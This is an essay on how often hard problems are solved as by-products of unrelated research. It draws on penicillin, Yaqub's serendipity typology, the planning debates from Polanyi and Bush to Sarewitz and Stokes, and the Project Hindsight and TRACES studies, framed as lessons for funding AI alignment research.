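# How often hard problems are solved as by-products of unrelated research, and what this means for funding AI alignment

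## What counts as a problem solved by unrelated research?

People sometimes solve a scientific or practical problem while working on something else, or on nothing in particular. How often this happens matters to research funders, who can put money straight into a problem or spread it over work that might turn out to help. Funders of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, face that choice now, and the history of science ought to help them make it. But published figures for the share of successes that came from work aimed elsewhere range from under 1% to 70%, and much of that spread comes from disagreement about what to count.

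Directed research is research begun to solve a named problem. Undirected research is begun to understand something, with no practical problem named in advance. Much research has both motives, and the political scientist Donald Stokes built a classification scheme around that fact. A by-product solution is a solution, or the decisive step in one, that came from work aimed at a different problem or at none.

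### Penicillin, counted twice

Penicillin is the example nearly everyone gives. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was studying staphylococci, a common cause of infected wounds. He was preparing a textbook chapter on them, according to the historical article *Alexander Fleming*. He kept culture plates on the bench and opened them now and then to look, which let in microbes from the air. Fleming (1929) reported in *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium* that the staphylococci around one large colony of mould had turned transparent and were dissolving. He grew the mould in broth, filtered the broth, and found that a good sample of the filtrate completely stopped staphylococci from growing even when diluted 800-fold. He called the filtrate penicillin.

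Fleming had not grown those plates to find a drug. His paper's title mentions a laboratory use for penicillin, isolating a bacterium then associated with influenza. Penicillin suppressed the microbes that usually crowded out this bacterium but left the bacterium itself unharmed. He also suggested that penicillin might work as an antiseptic, but this is the eighth of ten points in his summary, so by this account the drug was a by-product.

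But Fleming's broth was not yet a medicine. It lost most of its strength within two weeks at room temperature. Three years later the biochemists Clutterbuck, Lovell and Raistrick tried to purify the active substance and failed, according to Liljestrand's *Award ceremony speech* (1945) for the penicillin Nobel Prize. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain led the successful work at Oxford, which Henry Harris, a later head of their department, describes in the University of Oxford's *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Once Chain had an extract that did not harm mice, Florey saw that making a usable drug would take many people. From then on, everyone involved knew they were trying to make a drug. Norman Heatley devised a reliable test of a sample's strength and a way to recover penicillin as a stable salt. The team protected infected mice with it and then treated patients. In 1941 the team approached the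 American government, which agreed to start production at a laboratory in Illinois. Companies such as Pfizer joined in, and by late 1944 the drug was in common use among Allied forces, according to the National Museum of Australia.

So penicillin can be classified either way, depending on whether the problem was to discover that the mould dissolves bacteria or to give doctors a drug they could inject. Fleming was working on something else when he first saw the mould's effect, though he was not wholly unprepared for it. He had earlier found lysozyme, a substance in tears and saliva that dissolves some bacteria, and Liljestrand noted that Fleming had been looking for similar substances ever since. The injectable drug came from a directed programme at Oxford, but that programme grew out of undirected research. The biographical entry *Florey, Howard Walter* reports that Florey stressed he had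 conceived the work as an academic study and not as war work. Chain chose penicillin mainly because its instability was a challenge.

### Solutions, ingredients and off-topic results

People arguing about unrelated research tend to switch between three claims, and they often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that somebody needed an answer to a problem, and work aimed at another problem, or at none, supplied the final solution or its decisive step. This is called a by-product solution, and the claim bears most directly on whether a problem needs its own funding.

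It is much easier to prove that an essential ingredient came from elsewhere. An ingredient is a method, instrument or fact from earlier work that a later solution needed but that did not itself solve the problem. Fleming said in his Nobel lecture that lysozyme had not been prominent in practical treatment, but that he used much the same technique he had developed for it when penicillin appeared. Richard Westling had already described the species of mould in a Stockholm doctoral thesis in 1911. Almost any solution has ingredients like these, since researchers reuse tools such as the microscope and the culture plate. Counting ingredients will therefore give a high rate largely regardless of how the field works. That is a decent argument for keeping a stock of general knowledge, but a poor argument that the problem would have been solved without anybody working on it.

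Another claim is that a project produced something outside its stated topic. Suppose a health agency issues a request for applications, which sets money aside for research on a topic the funder has chosen, in this case diabetes. If one of the resulting papers later helps someone patent a cancer test, the agency has produced a spillover, which is a useful result outside the field or problem it was paying for. Spillovers may be large or trivial, so they can be very common in a field where the hard problems stay unsolved for decades.

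### Yaqub's four types of serendipity

Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has sorted lucky discoveries more carefully than most. Yaqub's *Serendipity* (2018) classifies 118 examples from the archives of Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who brought that word into the social sciences and collected examples of it for decades. Yaqub sorted them by whether the researcher was searching with a defined problem in mind and by which problem the discovery solved. This gave four types, named after Horace Walpole, whose use of "serendipity" in 1754 is the first on record; Merton; the American science administrator Vannevar Bush; and the economist Paula Stephan.

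| Type | Targeted search? | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | In 1897 Buchner, who wanted proteins from bacteria for immunisation, found that yeast extract without whole cells still ferments sugar |
| Mertonian | Yes | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Goodyear, after a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
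| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that a dried film inside held the broken pieces together; it became safety glass |

In the terms used above, Walpolian and Bushian discoveries are by-product solutions. Mertonian ones are not, because the researcher solves the problem he was already working on, as Goodyear did with rubber, and luck only helps him get there. Stephanian cases can go either way. Benedictus's flask seems to count, since he himself connected it to the injuries that flying glass caused in car accidents. Oersted's observation in 1820 that a compass needle moved each time he switched on a nearby current looks more like an ingredient of a solution, because getting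 from there to the telegraph took a decade and the work of people like Faraday and Morse. Surveys that ask scientists whether luck played a part in a discovery will also count cases like Goodyear's, which are no reason to fund unrelated research.

The boundaries between these categories are also blurry, as Yaqub admits. Fahlberg found saccharin in a programme that a sugar import company had set up and maintained, which makes his search look less free. Researchers can keep a second question in mind while they work on the first, as Fleming seems to have done after discovering lysozyme. Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina when trials showed another effect, is Walpolian. Economists mostly use "spillover" for research that one organisation does and another exploits. Viagra doesn't fit that usage well, because Pfizer redirected the drug largely in-house, but it still counts under the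 definition given above.

Yaqub separately describes four mechanisms by which the luck comes about. In theory-led serendipity, an observation stands out only because theory predicted something different. Observer-led serendipity depends on one person's skills, routines or instruments. Warren, a pathologist, kept noticing bacteria in stomach biopsies when specialists thought none lived there. Error-borne serendipity comes from spills, contamination and forgotten plates, and the physicist Max Delbrück spoke half-seriously of a principle of "limited sloppiness". Network-emergent serendipity depends on other people. Penzias and Wilson, for example, could make sense of the background radiation they had picked up only after they contacted physicists. A discovery belongs to one type but can draw on several mechanisms, and Yaqub doubts that any of them is enough alone. The discovery and development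 of penicillin involved a contaminated plate, an observer who knew what dissolving bacteria looked like, and a second team that picked up the work after the first had dropped it.

Defenders of basic research have long used serendipity to argue against steering science towards goals. Yaqub concludes that it does not necessarily strengthen the case for untargeted research or weaken the case for targeted research. Walpolian and Mertonian discoveries both come from targeted work, and if serendipity is as common there as in untargeted work, it gives no reason to prefer basic science. Yaqub also allows for the opposite result, because a few undirected discoveries might matter more than many small lucky ones. A funder would then learn more from the size of the discoveries than from their number.

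The database cannot settle which is right. It includes only discoveries that somebody had already called serendipitous, and Yaqub required only that each story be plausible. It has no comparable set of discoveries that went to plan, so it can't be used to calculate how often serendipity occurs. The University of Sussex's *Serendipity in research and innovation*, the web page for a later project that Yaqub leads, acknowledges that there is little evidence on how frequent serendipity is.

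### The unit and the denominator

A funder would like a base rate, which is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. That share then serves as a starting estimate for a new case. Choosing a different reference class, or counting something different, can change the rate enormously even though the history is the same.

A field can have several correct by-product rates, depending on what is counted. In an invented field, for example, funders pay for 1,000 projects, and researchers solve ten hard problems, four of them through projects aimed at something else. The by-product rate is 4/10, or 40%, per problem solved and 4/1,000, or 0.4%, per project. If each of the ten solutions rested on 50 earlier papers, 45 of them from other fields, the rate per earlier paper is 45/50, or 90%.

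None of them shows where a funder should put the next dollar, either, because that also depends on what the work cost. Suppose projects aimed at the ten problems took a tenth of the money and produced six solutions, while everything else took nine tenths and produced four. The directed projects then produced about 13 times as many solutions per dollar (6/0.1 = 60, against 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4). If the budget shares were swapped, the unrelated work would have produced six times as many per dollar, yet by-products would still be 40% of the solutions.

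Real figures differ in the same way. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) cites three. Scientists credited serendipity for 8.3% of the papers in the Citation Classics collection, where they look back on their key discoveries. A survey of more than 3,000 researchers gave 17%, and an article on anticancer drugs gave 33%. *Predictable serendipity* reports a serendipitous moment in about one in six major discoveries. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they describe different populations, may all include Mertonian luck, and are subject to a selection effect, since people mostly tell such stories when they end well.

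Penicillin again shows how much the count depends on the unit. It is one drug, but Yaqub finds perhaps eight strokes of luck in the events that led to it. The first is the local belief that a man had recovered from a fever after drinking from a pool beside a Peruvian quina tree, the source of quinine. Later ones include a synthetic dye, a slice of old potato on which Robert Koch noticed spots of different colours, and a mouldy melon from a fruit market that yielded a far more potent strain. If we count problems instead, it is hard to say whether "cure bacterial infection" was solved, since penicillin does nothing against tuberculosis or typhoid. Papers and patents are also poor units, because a single advance can lead to dozens of either, or to no patent at all.

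A case's type also depends on how long a period we consider. Goodyear's discovery looks like a Bushian accident if we consider only the moment his rubber touched the stove, but it becomes Mertonian if we include the ten years before. Teflon also changes type over a longer period. Plunkett was looking for a refrigerant and found a polymer too expensive to use, which is Stephanian. The case became Walpolian when the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas.

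In 1967 Florey said that his team had happened to hit an antibiotic that worked in humans, and that they could have worked with hundreds of others that would have remained "chemical curiosities". Success was unlikely if we count every antibacterial substance that someone might have picked in 1938, but certain if we count only the antibiotics in today's pharmacies. For a forecast, the useful reference class is one that somebody could have written down before knowing how things turned out.

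### What "general" research means in AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend. People who expect "general" work to solve it may mean either general AI research or open-ended alignment research. General AI research aims to make AI systems more capable or useful, and whatever it does for alignment is a by-product. Open-ended alignment research follows curiosity or theory to study how AI systems or minds work, without a specific safety task fixed in advance. Targeted alignment research, by contrast, starts from a specific failure or goal and measures progress against it. Companies already spend enormous sums on general AI research, so a charitable funder can add little if the solutions come from there. Open-ended alignment research would still need someone to fund it.

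## Why have planners and defenders of free inquiry disagreed about steering research?

By the late 1930s, British scientists were arguing about whether society should decide what they worked on. The best-known advocate of planning was J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist. In his 1939 book *The Social Function of Science*, he complained that scientists wasted effort through poor organisation and too often served profit and war. He wanted society to plan research for human welfare. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester who later turned to philosophy, opposed such planning for decades.

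### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared research to a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw as fast as possible. If they divide up the pieces and work alone, hardly any will fit together. If they work in sight of each other, each piece that goes in shows the others what might go in next, so whoever is best placed can take the next step without a master plan. But if one person directs every move, the group can do no more than that person can think of. Polanyi believed that scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's published results, and that central direction would bring science almost to a standstill.

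Polanyi also argued that nobody can aim basic science at a practical use, because the uses aren't visible yet. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were on a BBC panel when a question came up about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in line with E = mc². Einstein could hardly have had that in mind when he published the theory.

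The relativity story is good evidence that nobody can predict where a discovery will be needed, but not that hard problems get solved without anyone aiming at them. Polanyi himself said that a dozen or more major discoveries had to come between Einstein's theory and the atomic bomb, so relativity was one ingredient, and the people who finally built the bomb were working toward it deliberately.

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy has a similar gap. His helpers want to finish the whole picture, whereas a funder with a named problem wants only one corner. That funder could pay more people to work near that corner and still let them choose their own pieces. Polanyi accepted something close to this for science as a whole, since he wanted grants to move towards fields that scientists judged promising. But he denied that anyone could find the useful corner before the pieces around it were in place.

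Polanyi's one real case of failed planning is weak evidence. In 1945 the committee that advised on British university funding asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. A year later the Society sent universities a circular that singled out seven new schools of research. One was for analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned it to Polanyi, the professor of physical chemistry there. He took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on spontaneous growth. But universities could ignore the circular, so the case shows little about what planners could do with a budget.

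### Bush, Kilgore and postwar American science

The American version of the argument was about money from the start. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the government's wartime research office, and in November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how to apply its lessons in peacetime. *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) recommended generous public funding for basic research, with scientists in control of it. Bush wrote that medical discoveries had often come from "remote and unexpected sources". He expected progress against heart disease, kidney disease and cancer to come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps surprising the researchers who made them.

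Bush's reasoning was partly statistical. He argued that some fraction of basic projects was certain to produce something very useful, even though nobody could predict which ones. That is hard to dispute, but he didn't estimate the fraction, and a funder needs an estimate to compare basic research with a directed programme.

Bush also claimed less than people often think. He wrote that basic research supplies general knowledge that helps to answer many practical problems but may not completely answer any of them, and that providing the complete answers is the job of applied research. He was mostly claiming that basic research contributes to solutions, and only his passage on medicine comes close to predicting that solutions will emerge as by-products of unrelated work. He also welcomed coordination later in the process, and credited government leadership with getting penicillin from the laboratory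 to the troops in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken.

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had a rival plan. He wanted postwar science to serve specific social and economic goals, and he thought political considerations should help decide where federal money went, according to *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024). His bills would also have spread research money across the country and kept the patents from publicly funded work in public hands. Kilgore's case was as much about democracy as about discovery. He thought taxpayers' representatives should have a say in what research taxpayers funded, a view compatible with everything Bush said about surprises.

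Neither man got the agency he wanted. Bush's plan would have let a board of scientists choose the director, as Stokes recounts in *Completing the Bush Model*. By the time Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, other agencies had taken over nuclear, military and medical research. Stokes thought that although Bush's organisational plan failed, his ideas about basic research prevailed because scientists needed an argument for independence once the organisation could no longer guarantee it.

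Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which took over medical research, kept using Bush's argument. *New Horizons in Medical Research* (Van Slyke, 1946) presented NIH grants as federal money without government restriction. Van Slyke, who ran the grants programme, opposed targeting because "the bypaths often lead to more important findings" than the main roads. During the War on Cancer, NIH spokesmen said that cancer research benefits from work on other diseases. In 1997 critics in Congress and elsewhere complained that NIH spending didn't match the harm each disease caused. Harold Varmus, then the NIH director, replied that research aimed one way "frequently provides benefits in an unexpected direction".

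This argument implied that outsiders should leave the budget alone, which suited the people making it. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to test it with data. In a 2015 conference paper, Bhaven Sampat and Yaqub treated serendipity in this sense as a hypothesis to test. They proposed comparing the diseases that NIH grants were meant to address with those that the resulting papers and drugs addressed.

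### What the economic argument supports

Economists gave a different reason for public funding, one that doesn't depend on scientists' testimony. Richard Nelson set it out in 1959, and Arrow generalized it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Anyone who buys it can also copy it cheaply. Research is risky too, and nobody can fully insure against failure, because the insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed.

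Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and is worth $3 million, spread equally over ten industries. A firm in one of those industries that paid for it would get back $300,000 and lose $700,000, although society would gain $2 million overall. Arrow concluded that private firms will spend too little on research, and that the shortfall will be worst for basic research, whose results are useful only as inputs to other people's inventions.

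Arrow's conclusion is about who should pay for research and leaves open who should choose the topics. He mentioned agriculture, medicine and aeronautics as fields where governments had played an important part. He did argue for variety, suggesting that because there is little reason at the start of an inquiry to prefer one line of work to another, research should begin with many and drop the less promising ones as results come in. But a directed programme can also do this, by paying ten teams to try ten routes to the same target.

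Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, thinks industry and philanthropy would fund enough research without governments. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his argument that the case for public funding rests on a false "linear model", in which basic research feeds applied research and then technology. The linear model is a poor description of how most technologies develop, but Arrow's argument requires only that the results of research are valuable to others and hard to own.

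In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still accepted most of his 1959 paper. He still believed that basic findings should be open to everyone, since progress depends on many people trying competing ideas. In 1959 he had also half believed that basic researchers work with little awareness of practical uses, but he changed his mind after studying the history of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson also came to think that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly, because in many cases nobody had imagined the path that events took, so nobody could have given it a probability.

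### The case for steering

Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, used stories like the transistor's to attack Bush in *Saving Science* (2016). He called the free play of curiosity a "beautiful lie" about where modern technology came from. In his account, much of it came from the US Department of Defense, which had problems to solve and nearly unlimited money. The military paid for early jet engines that needed an overhaul about every hundred hours, and its purchases kept the young transistor industry in business. When the science of computing fell behind military needs, the department's research agency more or less created computer science as an academic subject. Sarewitz traced eleven of thirteen technologies essential to the iPhone to vital military investments.

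Sarewitz also argued that trying to build a working technology, such as a jet engine, exposes mistakes in the science behind it, and that a field without such a test can keep publishing mistakes for decades. His main example is Alzheimer's disease. Scientists have bred more than a hundred strains of mice to study it, and many compounds have helped the mice. Yet of 244 compounds that reached trials between 2002 and 2012, regulators approved one, and it doesn't work very well.

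Sarewitz's evidence has two problems. He started with famous successes and looked for military money behind them, which is the same mistake as collecting stories of lucky discoveries. The Pentagon funded so much research that he was bound to find some. The iPhone is also a poor example of successful steering, because nobody at the Pentagon was trying to make a consumer phone. The military succeeded in developing navigation satellites for its own purposes, and Apple's later use of them was a spillover.

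The Alzheimer's example is even more awkward for Sarewitz, because those researchers were working on a named disease. Their research was directed by the definition used here, and it mostly failed. Sarewitz would presumably answer that, besides naming a problem, somebody has to check the work against a technology that must perform, and control enough of the system to keep everyone on the task. That is a narrower claim than "directed research works".

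Disease advocates make the simpler claim that money for a disease will bring progress against that disease. Sarewitz describes Fran Visco, a trial lawyer with breast cancer who became the first president of the National Breast Cancer Coalition. In 1992 the coalition helped persuade Congress to put $210 million into a breast cancer programme run by the Army, which gave patients a say in choosing projects. In its first round the programme funded work by Dennis Slamon that NIH reviewers had turned down several times, on a targeted therapy that became the drug Herceptin. The Army didn't start that work. Slamon had linked the gene that Herceptin targets to worse outcomes in breast cancer in 1987, so the money seems to have rescued a promising line of research at a critical moment. That is still a good argument for having a second funder that chooses projects differently.

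After about twenty years and $2 billion, Visco was disappointed. She saw researchers rushing from one fashionable topic to the next and building careers around single genes. Steering had changed what scientists sought funding to study, but she doubted that it had done enough for patients.

### Stokes's two questions

Both camps often talk as if research lay on a line from pure curiosity to practical work, so that moving towards use means moving away from understanding. Bush accepted this trade-off and warned that applied research drives out pure research when the two mix. Donald Stokes replaced the line with a grid based on two separate questions, whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it.

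| | Use is not a motive | Use is a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks understanding | Pure basic research: Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Use-inspired basic research: Louis Pasteur on microbes |
| Does not seek understanding | Stokes gave this cell no name | Pure applied research: Thomas Edison on electric light |

Pasteur's mature work doesn't fit on a single line running from research for understanding to research for use. He wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the deepest level in order to save silkworms, sheep, wine and people with rabies. Putting him in the middle of the line would suggest that he was half-hearted about both aims, and a single point can't be at both ends. Stokes therefore folded the line at its midpoint into a right angle, so that each motive has its own axis and a project can score high on both. He added that the unnamed cell, for projects that score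 low on both, isn't empty, which helps to show that the two motives vary separately.

Like Pasteur, Irving Langmuir did research that was both basic and practical. He studied the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components, won a Nobel Prize for the physics and laid the basis for valuable company patents. Nelson came to believe that most modern research, including university research, belongs to fields that exist largely for practical reasons. He cited two surveys, from 1995 and 2002, in which industrial research managers named the academic fields that had helped them most. Most of those fields were in Pasteur's quadrant.

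If that is right, a funder can steer research towards a problem without giving up on understanding, so Bush's trade-off at least doesn't always hold. Polanyi's objection still applies, because nobody can learn from Pasteur's example which fundamental question to fund for a problem that nobody understands yet.

### What the grid leaves out

Stokes's grid sorts research by motive, so it can't show who solves a given problem. While heating a filament in a vacuum, Edison noticed an effect that might have led him to the electron if he had followed it up, but he wrote it down and went back to making lamps. Bohr had no immediate use in mind, and his ideas, as Stokes put it, "remade the world". The grid also records whether a researcher had a use in mind, but not which use. It therefore classifies Eduard Buchner, who discovered cell-free fermentation while looking for proteins for immunisation, the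 same way on use as a researcher who solves the problem he set out to solve. Estimating how often solutions are by-products requires telling these two cases apart.

Funders and researchers can also have different motives for the same work. In 1948 a reporter for *Fortune* found that the US Office of Naval Research had supported 80% of the papers at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Presumably the Navy had military reasons for paying and many of the physicists just wanted to do physics. The same paper could go in Pasteur's quadrant if classified by the funder's motive and in Bohr's if classified by the author's.

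Projects also may not fit neatly into the boxes. Stokes admitted that both motives come in degrees and that he had used yes-or-no answers because people like them. Nelson called molecular biology a hybrid because it studies the basic processes of life and much of it aims to treat disease. He also applied the grid to whole fields, whereas Stokes had mostly applied it to individuals' work. An oncology department may exist to cure cancer and still employ someone who only wants to know how cells divide, so surveys that rank fields can't show what motivated the useful projects within them.

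Recent studies have measured parts of Stokes's grid. Aslan and colleagues labelled about 90,000 NIH grants in three ways that avoided the words "basic" and "applied". About 82% of the grants concerned a disease, 38% involved clinical research and 13% answered a request for applications. The share of NIH research that counts as targeted could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 82%, depending on the label. None of the labels shows whether the researcher was seeking understanding, which was one of Stokes's two questions. The economic model in *Basic Research Spillovers, Innovation Policy and Growth* uses his categories more directly, but it treats academic science as Bohr's kind of work, a view that Nelson had abandoned. It also assumes that applied research produces innovations only within its target industry, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

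### Predictions that differ

Both sides agree that inventions draw on older science from many fields, so counting the earlier discoveries behind an invention won't settle their dispute. They also mostly agree that organised effort helps once a discovery has been made. They disagree about things that could be checked.

One point in dispute is what people were trying to do when they made the decisive step toward solving a practical problem. In a list of solved problems, Bush and Varmus should expect many where the person who made that step was working on something else, while Sarewitz should expect few. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight was an early attempt to check this by tracing weapons back to the research behind them.

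They also disagree about how well money stays on target. Disease advocates expect a grant for one disease to produce results mainly about that disease. NIH leaders have expected results to scatter, and if free inquiry has a special advantage here, the projects that scientists choose for themselves should scatter more than those a funder commissions. (In the NIH grant data, Aslan and colleagues found that the commissioned projects scattered slightly more.)

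The record of large directed programmes should show whether Polanyi or Sarewitz is right. Polanyi's argument implies that such programmes succeed when the necessary science already exists and stall when it doesn't, however much anyone spends. Sarewitz's implies that a determined customer with a working test can get the missing science done. To test this, we can compare programmes that began with a large gap in basic knowledge and had a clear test of success with those that began with a similar gap but had no such test.

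Old lists of open problems offer a way to test Polanyi's view that useful results are unpredictable. If he was right, the solutions should often have come from fields that the committees writing the lists would not have thought to fund. Funders can predict useful results better than he believed if the solutions came mostly from people already working on the listed problems, using approaches that experts at the time considered promising.

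## What did studies that traced innovations back to their origins find?

One way to test the claims of Bush's followers and critics is to trace successful innovations back to the earlier steps they depended on, and find out what the people behind each step were trying to do. Several teams have done this since the 1960s. Undirected research supplied 0.3% of the steps in one study and about 70% in another. Much of that gap comes from decisions the teams made before they started counting, such as how many years to go back.

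All of these studies count the steps that led to an innovation, and many of those steps supplied an ingredient of the solution rather than the solution itself. Their percentages therefore don't measure the share of problems that people solved while working on something else.

### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and Congress had begun to ask what the spending had produced. In 1965 the department's head of research ordered a study to find out. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) gives the full results.

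Teams of defence scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they compared each one with an older model that did much the same job, and looked for anything in the new one that relied on knowledge the old one had not used. They asked the engineer who had used that knowledge where it came from, then interviewed that source and asked again, until they reached whoever had the idea first. They called each step an event, meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams documented 710 events, and estimated that a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many.

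Project Hindsight, a US Department of Defense study, traced weapons systems back to 710 research and development events, and classified 91% of them as technology and 9% as science. A new howitzer, for example, needed only five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminium. Even the scientists mostly had a practical problem in mind, and undirected science supplied only about 0.3% of all events, or roughly two. The aim was a specific weapon or piece of equipment in 61% of events and a general technological need in another 27%. The remaining 12% included commercial products, basic research and events whose aim nobody could establish. An earlier summary of the project put the share motivated by a recognised defence need at nearly 95%.

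Hindsight also allows a rough comparison of what each research dollar produced. The department spent about $10 billion and paid directly for 85% of the events. Industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion on research over the same years but paid for only 15% of the events, and more than half of those came from defence-oriented companies. The department's money therefore produced over three times as many events per dollar (8.5% of the total per billion dollars, against 2.5%). The spending figures are estimates, and the department's own people did most of the tracing, but the difference is large enough to make it doubtful that weapons designers could have relied on other people's research.

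A directed step can also be a by-product. The teams repeatedly found that work for one weapon had ended up in another. For example, the Navaho missile needed guidance and propulsion that nobody yet knew how to build, so the Air Force set broad technical goals and let researchers try several approaches. The results were widely used in other weapons. Hindsight counted such work as directed because somebody had a military need in mind, even though it was aimed at a different problem from the one facing the later weapon's builders. The 0.3% figure therefore covers only the Bushian kind of by-product in Yaqub's scheme, and leaves out the Walpolian kind, where a targeted search solves something else.

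Hindsight's findings also support central planning less than its headline suggests. A significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people who were not recognised experts. In the cases the teams examined, other researchers had disagreed about the merit of the approach that eventually worked, and its advocate had left the group and found funding elsewhere. Planners were also poor at predicting what knowledge they would need. Before work began on the Lance missile, officials had been assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, yet about 41% of its events happened after development had started.

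### TRACES

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, which Hindsight had found little of. When an early version of the Hindsight report circulated among federal agencies in 1966, officials at the NSF and the White House science office were unhappy with how it treated basic research, and the Defense Department rewrote that part. The NSF then commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

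TRACES covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique that traps reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). The researchers sorted the events that preceded these innovations into three groups. Non-mission research sought knowledge without special regard for its use. Mission-oriented research sought information for a specific application, before anyone had built a prototype, and the third group was development and application. About 70% of the events were non-mission research.

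The ferrites history begins in 1895 with research on the chemistry of crystals. It then includes work in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years and the most activity in the 1930s. It ends in the early 1950s, when ferrites were first used commercially, in computers. Nobody studying crystals in 1895 could have been trying to build a computer memory, so their work was an ingredient in Polanyi's sense, meaning a discovery whose use nobody could yet see.

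Non-mission events were most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. About 70% of them had happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events. At least ten years before it, 85% of the non-mission events and 62% of the mission-oriented events had happened.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hindsight's teams mostly ignored anything from before 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Many of the weapons went into development in the 1950s, so for those the teams looked back ten or fifteen years. That was probably too short for undirected research to show up. Hindsight estimated that results from directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some results from undirected research took 20 years or more.

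The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much the time window matters. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year limit would remove 70% of those, leaving 21. If the other 30 were all spread over time like the mission-oriented ones, the limit would remove 38% of them, leaving about 19. Non-mission research would then account for 21 of 40 events, or just over half. Even if the limit removed none of the other 30, the non-mission share would be 21 of 51, or 41%. The limit therefore lowers the non-mission share, but on its own doesn't bring it close to 0.3%.

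Hindsight's events become rarer towards the start of its window, which is decent evidence that the window excluded little earlier research that mattered. But the method would produce some of that decline anyway, because the teams left out whatever the older weapon had already used.

Another difference is that Hindsight mostly studied improvements to existing things, while TRACES studied new ones. Going from the first Minuteman missile to the second took some 50 technological advances, hardly any of which made much difference alone. Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are research tools, so it is not very surprising that their histories include people seeking knowledge. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed Hindsight, accepted that his results would probably not hold for the first atomic bomb, which seemed to result from a small number of very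 important events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists.

The two studies also labeled similar work differently. TRACES could count the development of a new magnetic material as non-mission research if it had no specific application in mind. Hindsight would probably have called the same work technology research for a general need, a group that made up 27% of its events. Counting that whole group as undirected would raise Hindsight's figure from 0.3% to about 27%. That is surely too generous, since most of these people knew roughly what their work was for, but it shows that labels could account for as much of the gap as the time window does. TRACES also let the team for each innovation classify its own events, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

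Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a welding method. Isenson defended this on the grounds that every advance in a weapon is needed, since a transistor would be of little value in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts were still big, leaky and heavy. Equal weighting is reasonable for explaining why a particular weapon works, but it is a poor guide to what to fund, because parts that are equally necessary may not be equally hard to get. An engineer who needs a better capacitor can usually pay somebody to make one, but it is much less clear that anybody could have ordered a transistor before physicists understood how electrons behave in solids. Isenson more or less agreed, writing that people who knew nothing of that physics could hardly have invented the transistor, and he warned readers not to treat his findings as a verdict on fundamental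 research.

Both sponsors got answers that suited them. The Defense Department's study found that the department's own money had paid for most of what it used, and the NSF's found that research without a mission was the foundation of modern technology. This doesn't prove that either team cheated, but the Defense Department's study looked at improved weapons over a short window, which favoured directed research, while the NSF's looked at new inventions over a long window, which favoured the undirected research that the NSF funded.

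### The Army tries again

In 2004 the Army's head of science and technology, Thomas Killion, asked for a smaller version of Hindsight covering four newer weapons: the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) summarised the results in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*. They identified 134 events that had a major impact on the weapons. These included inventions and some management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the tank.

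Government laboratories produced about 40% of the events, industry about 28%, and the two working together about 20%. Most of the events came late, during the development of a specific system. This agrees with Hindsight, but Lyons and colleagues warned against concluding that basic research was unimportant, because they had counted only improvements over the previous weapon. They pointed out that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to the quantum theory of the early twentieth century and found important events throughout that history.

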